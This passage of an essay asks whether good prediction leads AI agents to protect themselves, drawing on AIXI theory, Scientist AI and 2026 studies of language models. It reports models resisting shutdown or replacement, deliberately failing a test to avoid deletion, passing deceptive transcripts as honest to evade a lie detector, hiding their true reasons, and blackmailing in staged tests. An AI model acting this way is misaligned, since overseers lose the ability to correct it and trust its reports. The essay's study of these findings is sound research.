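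A general tendency towards variety can't easily explain what a particular animal does. A mouse adds to the disorder of the universe while it lives, and so does its body after a cat kills it, so the tendency doesn't explain why the mouse runs from the cat. Kiefer can say that the mouse's constraints make it run, and he accepts that much of what living things do maintains their constraints. But then the constraints explain the mouse's self-preservation, and evolution is the obvious source of those constraints.

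Kiefer also thinks that real motivation requires what researchers call mortal computation, in which a system's knowledge depends on the particular physical state of its parts and is lost when they fail. A program on an ordinary computer can move to another machine, because engineers design chips so that small random changes in the electronics don't affect it. Kiefer believes that brains are mortal computers, and that random fluctuations in their parts influence what an animal decides to do.

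If that is right, an animal has more to lose than a program with a backup. But a robot with a low battery and a flat prior would still take the risk, even if nobody could copy its software.

Mortality matters more for a robot whose goal is to get jobs finished, because a mortal robot can't have a backup that could replace it equally well.

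## Can an agent predict well and not protect itself?

A weather-forecasting program can predict rain very well, but it does nothing to stop a technician from switching it off. So good prediction doesn't entail self-preservation. A defender of the predictive view can accept this, because the program doesn't use its forecasts to decide what to do and so isn't an agent. If Hawkins is right, the neocortex on its own isn't an agent either. A counterexample to the predictive view would have to be a system that acts on its predictions.

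The low-battery robot with a flat preference prior acted on its predictions but neglected its survival. Someone who thinks self-preservation follows from prediction might suspect that the robot was too simple, and that a much better predictor would protect itself. The most useful test cases are therefore agents that predict as well as possible and agents whose only goal is to predict.

### AIXI and the anvil

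AIXI, developed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is the standard mathematical model of an ideal predictor that also acts. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program that could be producing these observations and rewards, and each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight. AIXI drops the programs that its observations contradict, averages the predictions of the rest by weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could do this, because there are infinitely many programs. But if one of them describes the world, AIXI's predictions about the results of the actions it actually takes become about as good as that program's.

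Each of these programs describes a world that sends observations to AIXI and receives its actions. AIXI isn't in any of those worlds, whereas a real machine would be a box of electronics that an anvil could crush. AIXI might learn that anvils flatten such boxes without ever concluding that an anvil could stop its own calculations. It might even drop an anvil on its own box to see what happened. Researchers call this the anvil problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts this kind of agent with Emmy, an imaginary agent who is made of the same pieces as the rest of her world and so also has to think about herself.

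*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) showed, however, that AIXI can take its own death into account. Some of the programs it considers stop producing output, so the probabilities it gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.97, the paper interprets the missing 0.03 as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die, meaning that it will receive no more observations. The paper proves that AIXI acts as if death were a state with a reward of zero for ever, although death is not part of its definition. AIXI still cannot represent an anvil that only damages it, for example by leaving it running but making it choose badly.

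It is also bad at judging danger. Suppose AIXI starts out giving equal probability to a safe world and to one that is the same except for a 1 per cent chance of death at every step. Each step it survives is slight evidence for the safe world. After 500 steps, the dangerous world has a probability of under 1 per cent, even if that is the world AIXI is in. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, on the path it actually takes, shrinks to zero whatever the true chance. The only evidence that could correct the estimate is its own death, which it can't observe. (It can go on avoiding a cliff, because if it never jumps it never gets evidence that jumping is safe.)

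### Rewards above and below zero

Most learning agents behave the same if a constant is added to or subtracted from every reward. AIXI may not, because its reward for being dead stays at zero when the other rewards shift.

If an agent gets a reward of 0.7 for a good day and 0.2 for a bad one, and death counts as zero, it should stay alive. If 1 is subtracted from the reward for each day, a good day is worth −0.3 and a bad one −0.8. The agent still prefers good days to bad ones, but now it prefers death to either. Martin and colleagues prove this for a version of AIXI that already knows how its world works. If its rewards are never negative and it has some option worth more than zero, it never takes an action that means certain, immediate death. If its rewards are always negative, it takes such an action as soon as it can.

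The agent with negative rewards predicts the results of its actions perfectly, chooses by those predictions, and ends itself at the first opportunity. It is a clear counterexample to the claim that predictive agents must preserve themselves. It could still be one if the claim covered only agents that last. If no action available in its first thousand steps were fatal, the agent would last a thousand steps, predicting perfectly, without trying to protect itself.

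Martin and colleagues suggest that such an agent could be useful because it would have a reason to destroy itself once it became capable enough to find a way, which might prevent it from becoming dangerously intelligent. Even so, they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be a safety risk.

### An agent that only wants to be right

AIXI pursues rewards, and perhaps an agent whose only goal was to predict correctly would behave differently. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compares four agents that predict much as AIXI does but have different goals: rewards, a fixed goal, correct predictions and knowledge. The knowledge-seeker tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its world as it can. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) presents it as an agent that needs no teacher and simply explores.

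Ring and Orseau give each agent a "delusion box", which stands for any means of tampering with its own inputs, such as taping a photograph over a robot's camera. The reward-seeker sets the box to report the maximum reward. If it would otherwise average half the maximum, it starts using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. The goal-seeker uses the box to show itself that it has reached its goal. The prediction-seeker has the box produce a simple sequence that it can predict correctly forever, much as it could predict its inputs in a dark room. Only the knowledge-seeker mostly leaves the box alone, because it would learn nothing from a sequence it had written itself.

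At this stage nothing can kill the agents. Ring and Orseau then put each agent's program inside its environment, which can overwrite it. For comparison, they define a survival agent, which gets a point for every step at which its program is unchanged. In a simple case, the environment can change an agent's program only by replacing it with a "simpleton" program that always does the same thing. The reward-seeker gets the maximum reward from its box for exactly as long as its program is unchanged, so its best strategy is the same as the survival agent's.

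The prediction-seeker also needs to stay intact, because the simpleton would let in the real world's observations, which are much harder to predict. It should therefore behave much like the survival agent. But it has to look at the world to see a threat coming, and that causes prediction errors. Ring and Orseau call this its "cruel dilemma" and think it may well choose the box. The goal-seeker might look for a safe place to use its box, or use it at once if pursuing the real goal looked dangerous. The knowledge-seeker also tries to survive, but it has to keep learning as well as stay intact.

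(These results are less secure than the theorems about AIXI. Ring and Orseau mostly offer "statements" and "arguments" instead of proofs, and the comparisons with the survival agent are about agents that already know how their world works.)

The prediction-seeker protects itself even though its only goal is prediction, which is good evidence for the predictive view. But it does so for the reason the instrumental view gives, with correct predictions in place of coffee. It gets a point for each correct prediction and can't get any more once something replaces it. Its self-protection also depends on the points being positive.

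### Counting hits or adding up losses

Engineers usually score a predictor by its loss, which for many predictors is the surprisal of what actually happened. Suppose an agent's loss averages 0.2 nats a step, so its total loss is 2 nats after ten steps and 20 after a hundred. An agent that aims to keep its total loss low does better the sooner it stops. One that aims to keep its average loss low has no preference between ten steps and a hundred, because the average is 0.2 either way.

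An agent that minimises its average error can still have a reason to stop or continue. If its error has averaged 0.2 over ten steps and it expects 0.4 over the next ten, continuing would raise its average to 0.3, so it should stop now. If it expects its error to fall, it should continue. If the same agent is instead scored on total points, with one for each correct prediction, and is right 80 per cent of the time, it earns 8 points in ten steps and 80 in a hundred, so it should try to last as long as possible. The agent can make the same forecasts in all these cases.

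A free energy theorist can answer that stopping is itself surprising for a system that typically keeps running. If the probability of being off is one in a million, being off has a surprisal of 13.8 nats. But an agent that accumulates 0.2 nats of surprisal per step while running reaches the same total after 69 steps. If the surprisal of being off counted only once, an agent with more than 69 steps ahead of it would still lower its total by stopping.

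So the answer works only if the calculation keeps adding a penalty of 13.8 nats for every later step the agent is off, when no agent is left to be surprised. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote calculated their penalty of 1,382 this way. A designer can do the same, but it adds a preference for staying on.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

The agents so far have changed what they observe by acting, but a forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), the staff of a company argue about what their new prediction machine will do. An intern points out that several different predictions could each come true if the machine made them, so it would have to choose between them somehow. A mathematician replies that training only moves the machine's predictions towards what happened and doesn't reward it for planning, though nobody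 in the story turns out to be entirely right.

Suppose people trust a machine that forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it publishes a probability of 0.5, enough customers withdraw their money to give the bank a 0.5 chance of failing. If it publishes 0.99, nearly everyone does, and the chance is 0.99. Both forecasts are accurate, but their expected losses are very different:

−0.5 ln 0.5 − 0.5 ln 0.5 = 0.69, and

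−0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 = 0.06.

Training that only nudges the forecast towards what happened does not, on average, move it from 0.5, because the bank fails about as often as the machine predicted. But training that tries out different ways of forecasting and keeps those with the lowest losses favours 0.99, even if nobody gives the machine a goal about banks.

A wrong forecast can even have a lower expected loss than an accurate one. If publishing a forecast of 0.9 made the bank fail with probability 0.99, the expected loss would be 0.13, far lower than for an accurate forecast of 0.5.

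A machine that has learned to influence the world through its forecasts doesn't necessarily protect itself. Suppose its owners ask for the probability that it will still be running next year, and then keep it running with that probability. Forecasts of 0.99 and 0.01 would have the same expected log loss, about 0.06. Minimising loss on this one question therefore favours certainty, which the machine could get by forecasting that it will be switched off. (Thornley's shutdown theorem had a similar symmetry.) If the machine's later forecasts count too, the result depends on whether the score adds up hits, which favours running for longer, or losses, which favours being switched off.

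### Predictors that learn from their own words

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that language models are unusual active inference agents. On this view, they perceive through training, when they learn to predict text, and they act through their outputs, because people put much of what they write on web pages, carry out the plans in it and pick up ideas from it. In 2023 the models mostly lacked a fast way to perceive the effects of their actions, since developers trained a new generation only about once a year.

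Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to close this loop. The slowest way is to train the next model on web pages the last one wrote. A faster way is to train new versions on people's conversations with the old ones, and the fastest is to let a model learn continuously from its users' replies. They expected that as the loop tightened, models would become more self-aware and start changing the world to fit their predictions.

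*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a forum post that mostly sets out Jan Kulveit's ideas, describes a model that finds a very good way to explain a mathematical formula. People learn the explanation from a chatbot, and it spreads into papers and blogs. Training the next model on those strengthens whatever computation produces the explanation, because that computation now predicts more of the text. According to the post, this doesn't require the model to want anything or to have instrumental goals. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026) applies the same idea to models working inside other software, and counts the results of their outputs there as actions too.

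The example is convincing, but it shows the explanation sustaining itself, not the model. One could say that the computation behind the explanation preserves itself, because its outputs make it more likely to reappear in the next model. That is a kind of selection that works on patterns instead of animals. The original model gains nothing by continuing to run. Its owners could delete it the day after the explanation spread, and the next model would still learn the explanation. Closing the loop also doesn't give a model a preference prior for its own survival.

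Kiefer describes a more worrying possibility, in which a powerful model that could base its predictions on its own earlier outputs might in theory learn to take over resources so that it received only inputs that were easy to predict. In a footnote, he identifies this with active inference. Such a model would have a reason to protect whatever kept its inputs predictable. Whether that included the model itself would again depend on how the time after it stopped counted towards its score.

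### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, proposes building a powerful predictor that would not try to protect itself, called Scientist AI. It would answer questions by generating hypotheses about the world and working out probabilities from them. It would have no lasting goals or awareness of its own situation, and it would only compute answers.

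Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) gave the proposal a mathematical form in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They worry that a model that learns to imitate human writing may also imitate human drives, including self-preservation. They therefore propose training data that records who said what. If someone wrote "I must not die", Scientist AI would learn that this person wrote it on a certain date, and would not learn to write such things itself.

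They also require what they call consequence-invariant training. Developers train the predictor on a fixed set of data, and never reward it, penalise it or choose between versions of it because of what happened after people used its forecasts. It can still predict the effects of publishing a forecast. Where several forecasts would each come true if published, as in the bank example, separate software chooses one by explicit rules that people can check, so the predictor's loss doesn't determine whether customers hear 0.5 or 0.99. The rules might, for example, favour the forecast less likely to cause harm.

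Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that starts at zero and goes up or down by 1 at each step. The predictor forecasts the chance of a rise, and any forecast between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes the true chance. A predictor with a hidden preference for +5 could steer the number there by forecasting 0.75 whenever it was below 5 and 0.25 whenever it was above. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this. If it forecasts 0.75 at +3, it has to forecast 0.25 at −3, so any pull towards +5 comes with an equal pull towards −5.

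They point out that this symmetry doesn't stop a predictor from steering towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. It may not stop a predictor from steering towards its own survival either. The symmetry applies only to futures that can be swapped without changing any probabilities, and "still running" and "switched off" can rarely be swapped that way. So the main argument against a drive to survive is that the training never rewards one.

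A predictor might still turn out dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on this:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of loss before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a predictor would have to make many false forecasts that all supported the same plan to escape human control, for example by copying itself to another server. This is plausible, but nobody can calculate *R* or *C* for a real system, and they acknowledge that tests could refute a low estimate of *R* but not confirm it.

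Kulveit's loop could also return by its slowest route, through the training data passed from one predictor to the next. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to record the effects of one predictor's forecasts in the data for its successor, which would then learn that the bank failed after a forecast of 0.99. No training run rewards a predictor for causing the failure, so this differs from a machine that optimises over the loop. But forecasts that shape the data could still influence each new version, and the limit above applies to only one predictor at a time.

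Scientist AI is not yet a working system. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), it will have "no instinct to survive", and LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build it, plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027. Even if it works as intended, a defender of the predictive view can argue, as with the weather program, that it predicts but isn't an agent. Bengio and his colleagues would agree, since they put any agency into separate software, and they don't claim to have shown that agents built this way are safe.

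### What prediction needs before it protects itself

Suppose a program forecasts electricity demand and is right on 90 per cent of days. When it forecasts very high demand, the grid operator cuts off less important users, including the program's own computer, for the next 30 days. Tonight its model predicts very high demand tomorrow. A false forecast of low demand would keep the program running. Whether it gives that forecast depends on what we build into it besides the ability to predict.

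- **Its output has to affect whether it keeps running.** In this example it does, but most weather programs have no such influence.
- **Something has to choose its outputs by their results.** This could be planning by the program itself, or training that keeps whatever scores best in use. If its training only matches forecasts to past demand, it gives the true forecast and loses power.
- **Its model has to include the power cut and get the danger roughly right.** The program might know everything about demand and nothing about where its own electricity comes from.
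- **Its score has to make being off worse than running.** If it gets a point for each correct forecast, the true forecast earns 1 point and then nothing. The false one earns nothing tonight but about 27 points over the next 30 days, so the program gives the false forecast. If it tries to keep its number of errors low instead, the true forecast costs nothing, while the false one costs 1 error tonight and about 3 more later. It then gives the true forecast and loses power.
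- **Its score has to look far enough ahead.** If only tonight's forecast counts, the true one is best under either way of scoring.

An engineer could add all five of these without any help from natural selection, and could also leave any of them out.

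## What self-preservation in language models shows

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. It is adjusted slightly as it goes, so that it gives the actual next word a higher probability. Developers don't reward it for surviving or completing tasks at this stage. In post-training, they use worked examples and rewards to teach it to answer helpfully and finish tasks.

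A finished language model is therefore a predictor that people have given goals. It has no body to rebuild, and it didn't evolve as animals did. But evolved creatures wrote nearly all the text it learned from, and most of them didn't want to die. If the model acts to keep itself running, it may have learned to do so from that text, so its behavior is not clear evidence against the evolutionary view.

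### Three explanations

The imitation explanation is that a model protects itself because a character in its position would do so in the text it learned from. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If imitation is the cause, self-preservation should vary with the training text and with how the scenario is worded, and it could appear even when it doesn't help the model with any task.

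The task explanation follows the instrumental view, in that the model infers it has to keep running to finish its job. If this explanation is right, the model should accept being switched off once the job no longer depends on it, whatever happens to it afterwards.

The preference explanation is that the model values its own continuation. If so, it should prefer not to be deleted even if the work will get done without it, and the wording of the scenario shouldn't matter much.

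Imitation can overlap with the other two explanations, because a model could learn a lasting preference, or a habit of reasoning about means and ends, from text. Evidence that a model prefers to keep running is therefore not evidence against imitation.

### Changing what the agent stands to lose

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SURVAIVAL*, gave 15 models a decision about themselves in 142 scenarios. In one, a hospital's pharmacy agent has to report a safety problem with its own dose checks, and the report will get it switched off. A simulated human leaves the decision to the agent, which acts through simulated software. A language model judged whether the agent had tried, for any reason, to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The study then applied fixed rules to the agent's actions to check whether the human's need had been met.

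Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 episodes, and in 70 per cent of those cases the human didn't get the outcome they needed. The self-preservation rate was 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon and 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Haiku 5.5 was near the top at 61 per cent, but in 43 per cent of its cases it handed the decision back to the human. Zhang and colleagues counted that as delay, though they accept that it can be reasonable.

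They also took 12 of the scenarios and changed one circumstance at a time. In the original versions, agents cited their own fate in 10 per cent of all episodes and the task in 12 per cent. When agents faced a restricted mode instead of permanent deletion, they cited their own fate in 3 per cent of episodes and still cited the task in 12 per cent. When the scenario made clear that the work would get done without them, they cited the task in about 6 per cent of episodes and their own fate as often as in the original versions.

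Three other changes also reduced only the cases in which the agent cited the task. In the first, the human asked for the first steps one at a time instead of leaving everything to the agent. In the second, the human put the people at risk first. The third exaggerated the consequences into a disaster.

In the cases citing the task, agents behaved much like the robot that lost its reason to recharge when it had an equally good replacement, which is good evidence for the task explanation. The cases citing the agent's own fate fit the preference explanation, but they fit imitation just as well, because machines facing permanent deletion are much more common in fiction than machines facing a restricted mode. An agent that isn't facing deletion also has less to say about its fate. But the change went beyond what agents said, since the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome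 fell from 24 to 12 per cent.

The reason an agent gives a human may not be its real one. The researchers saved the intermediate reasoning of three models. One of these models, gpt-oss-120b, showed self-preservation in 79 episodes. Its reasoning was mainly about its own survival in 35 of those episodes, but it gave the human that reason in only 17 of the 35.

A better test keeps the decision the same and changes whether the consequences fall on the agent itself. In one experiment, agents took a short knowledge test. When a high score meant that a new model would replace them and their weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) would be deleted, they answered wrongly on purpose in 24 per cent of episodes, compared with 5 per cent when the score changed nothing. In another experiment, agents labelled transcripts to train a lie detector. They passed off deceptive transcripts as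 honest in 21 per cent of episodes if the detector would monitor them, and in 7 per cent if it would monitor another agent or a human employee.

Two further comparisons suggest that some of what counts as self-preservation here isn't about the self. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory showed self-preservation in 10 per cent of episodes, but in 54 per cent when that memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. And agents bent the rules to save an ordinary software tool from a cost cut at least as often as to save themselves (64 and 51 per cent, a difference that could be chance).

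These results have limits. The 12 scenarios share one plot, so the changes might have different effects in other situations. A single model played every human, and it stayed silent after handing over the decision, whereas a real manager would probably ask what was happening. Most models went through each scenario only twice.

### When the shortcut is useful

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) ran a simpler test of the task explanation. They gave ten models seven office jobs, such as finishing an analysis before the agent's computer shut down, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. Some shortcuts kept the agent's workspace running, and others gave it money or computing power. Agents took a shortcut in 5.1 per cent of the 1,680 runs. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5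 never took a shortcut.

Blocking the official procedure made the biggest difference, raising the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37. When the rules allowed the shortcut, agents took it in about 8 per cent of runs if it helped and in under 1 per cent if it didn't. Raising the stakes of the job or adding a threat to the agent's existence changed nothing.

The task explanation predicts this, and a strong preference for continuing should have shown up when the researchers added the threat. But the seven jobs were mostly not about the agent's survival, and three of them produced 85 per cent of the cases. The result is stronger evidence that models take useful shortcuts than of why they would protect themselves.

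### Judging one's own replacement

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistency instead. Suppose an installed model averages 80 on some tests and a possible successor averages 82. A company might reasonably decide either way on whether two points justify the trouble of switching. But a model's answer shouldn't depend on which of the two systems it is. The researchers gave 23 models 1,000 such cases twice, telling each model once that it was the installed system and once that it was the successor. They counted the cases in which a model opposed the switch as the installed system but supported it as the successor.

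Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40 per cent of cases. The rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4. The models' answers in the installed role included switching costs and risks that the case hadn't mentioned, while their answers in the other role dismissed the same costs. The reversals were most common when the two systems were nearly equal.

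No task depended on the model's survival here, so the task explanation accounts for little of this pattern. But a model that treated its assigned role as a position to argue for, as a barrister treats a client's case, would produce the same pattern even if it didn't care about its own survival.

Migliarini and colleagues tried to rule out indecision by asking each model to judge the same cases as an outsider. In the models with the highest rates, judgments made in the installed role differed from the outsider's more than those made in the successor role did, and they conclude that resistance to replacement drives the effect. This doesn't rule out that the models were arguing for whichever side they were assigned, as a barrister does. The successor always had the better average, so a model speaking for the installed system had the weaker case and had to stray further from a neutral verdict.

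A low rate doesn't always show good judgement either. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when identified by its own name and given real test results, agreed to be replaced by almost any challenger, including some that scored lower.

### Treasure behind a poisoned field

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight language models into a world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures that gather food on a grid. Each agent loses energy at every step and dies when it runs out. The researchers explained these rules to the agents but never told them to stay alive.

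In one experiment, the agent had to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied when the path was safe. When the path crossed a poisoned field and the instructions warned that anyone who stepped on it would die soon, their compliance fell from 100 to 33 per cent. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 50 to 33 per cent. Three larger models always complied, with or without the poison, so the headline drop occurred in three of the eight models. The percentages seem to come from six trials per condition, in which case 33 per cent would mean the model complied in two trials.

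Masumori and Ikegami interpret the drop as survival taking priority over the task. However, the models that entered the poison moved only about 6.7 squares north on average, compared with about 14 on the safe path, which suggests that they died before reaching the treasure. If so, even an agent that cared only about the treasure would have had no reason to set out. The models could also have treated the warning as an instruction to stay off the field.

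In another experiment, two starving agents were side by side with no food in sight. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials, but in only 17 per cent when the researchers added a sentence telling it that it was a player in a simulation game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without that sentence. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually shared its energy. Because GPT-4o attacked less often when told it was in a game, Masumori and Ikegami suggest that its attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. But the drop also shows that its behaviour depends a great deal on the story it is given, as the imitation explanation predicts.

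The researchers think the models absorbed survival habits from human writing. That is plausible, but all eight models had learned from such writing, so the experiment couldn't show how a model trained without it would behave.

### Before and after training

Comparisons between differently trained models are more informative. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained small language models from scratch, varying only what the text contained about AI. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including stories about machines like HAL 9000. The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations and asked whether an AI assistant would behave well or misbehave in a way that would serve many different goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

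The model trained on ordinary text chose the misbehaving option 45 per cent of the time, and the model trained on filtered text chose it 31 per cent of the time. A third model, trained with extra documents about AI systems behaving well under pressure, chose it 9 per cent of the time. Those documents made up about 1 per cent of its training text. After all the models went through the same post-training and were told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first still chose the misbehaving option 34 per cent of the time and the third 9 per cent.

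This is the strongest evidence for imitation, because only the text differed. But many of the questions concerned deception or flattery rather than survival. Choosing at random would produce misbehaviour half the time, so a rate of 45 per cent is little evidence of a drive. The filter also left in all the novels and diaries in which people fear death. The study therefore shows that what people write about machines matters, but not how much their writing about themselves does.

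Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives a similar explanation for its models' harmful behaviour in staged tests where they faced replacement. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that Anthropic's researchers believe the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* also quotes the company as saying that its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those tests.

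Other work suggests that post-training can strengthen or weaken signs of self-preservation. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a 2023 questionnaire study by Ethan Perez and colleagues. Models with more training on human ratings of their answers were more likely to say they preferred to avoid shutdown. By contrast, when Migliarini and colleagues compared two models built on the same base, the one with ordinary post-training reversed its verdict in 76.6 per cent of cases, and the one also trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length did so in 33.2 per cent.

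The second model also thinks for longer before it answers, and this, rather than goal-directed training, could account for much of its lower rate of self-preservation. When Migliarini and colleagues changed only the amount of thinking in another model, gpt-oss-20b, its rate fell from 69.8 per cent at the lowest setting to 37.9 at the highest. Either way, these results are hard to reconcile with Hinton's prediction that a sufficiently intelligent agent will derive the goal of surviving, since here more reasoning went with less self-preservation.

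Developers can also train the behaviour into a model directly. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that learned from single question-and-answer exchanges to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. The behaviour carried over to 36 interactive scenarios. In one, a user kept asking for a short incident note, and the model kept recommending that the user keep it available. By contrast, Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, used 500 synthetic texts to make a model write about its own ending with more acceptance, though he measured only its wording. A few hundred examples can evidently change how a model talks about its end, even without a task that depends on its survival.

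Most of this evidence favours imitation as the original source of self-preservation in language models. But developers now put much more effort into training by reward, and a LessWrong commenter on *the persona selection model* asks whether models will become less like characters as that training grows. If they do, the task explanation could matter more for later models than for the ones in these studies.

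### Staged scenes and unclear instructions

Some tests come close to assigning the model a role. The instructions in *Survive at All Costs* (2026) describe the task as "a scenario simulation" and ask for both "superficial thoughts" to show users and "true inner thoughts" that nobody will ever know. A model that follows these instructions well will write a character whose private thoughts differ from what it shows users. Wording can matter even without such instructions. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that longer, more elaborate prompts increased talk of self-preservation in 10 of 12 models.

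Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite follow-up work that attributes much of this to ambiguous instructions. When Migliarini and colleagues explicitly told one model to accept replacement, its self-preservation rate fell from 76.6 to 32.1 per cent. Thorstad suggests that a machine might prefer to carry on only until someone asks it to stop. That fits much of the drop, but not the cases that remained.

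Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Claude Opus 4 acted harmfully in 55.1 per cent of the samples where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was being tested. In their own study the effect was much smaller. Two models remarked in their reasoning, in nearly every episode, that it was probably a test, but still showed self-preservation in 29 and 48 per cent of episodes. The high rates are therefore unlikely to come from models mistaking the test for a real situation. The models could still be role-playing, since that doesn't require believing the situation is real.

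Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards self-preservation but has serious weaknesses. Only two of the studies dealt with self-preservation. Both relied on artificial crises, and neither could exclude role-play or simple instruction-following. Their search ended in August 2025, so the review doesn't cover the matched comparisons in SURVAIVAL or the ordinary office jobs in *Instrumental Choices*. Those two studies are better designed, but they don't exclude role-play either.

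### Evolution at second hand

All of these models learned by predicting text, yet their rates of self-preservation range from almost zero to well over half. Migliarini and colleagues measured rates of 61.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though both models do well on a hard science exam. Learning to predict well therefore doesn't determine how strongly a system will try to preserve itself. A defender of the predictive view can reply that these models predict text, not their own condition, so they lack the expectation of continuing to exist that the argument depends on. A model that learned continuously from the effects of its own outputs would be a fairer test.

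The instrumental view explains the results better. It fits the findings that agents took shortcuts when the shortcuts were useful and cited the task less often when the work would get done anyway. It doesn't explain why they still cited their own fate just as often.

On the metabolic view, the agents in the knowledge test are much like Nave's control centre. They have no precarious body, yet the prospect of deletion made them more likely to fail on purpose. We can't tell whether anything was at stake for them by counting their actions.

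If imitation is the main source of self-preservation in language models, evolution is still part of the explanation, but only indirectly. Natural selection produced people who fear death, and the models learned from what those people wrote. Similarly, when a farmer plays a recording of a blackbird's alarm call to keep birds off the cherries, selection explains why blackbirds make that call, and so why the recording sounds as it does. But selection never acted on loudspeakers, and the loudspeaker gains nothing from the call.

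This supports the claim that selection gave living things self-preservation, and it makes a weak version of the claim that nothing else would produce it defensible. But it doesn't support the reassurance that Zador and LeCun drew from that second claim, because a machine can copy the behaviour from evolved creatures without having evolved itself.

A survival drive copied from human writing should also differ from an inherited one. How hard an animal tries to stay alive depends on how much its survival adds to reproduction, whereas a model's efforts should depend on what people have written, and people have written about self-sacrifice as well as survival. In the same simulated world, where energy was scarce, GPT-4o usually attacked its neighbour and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave its energy away.
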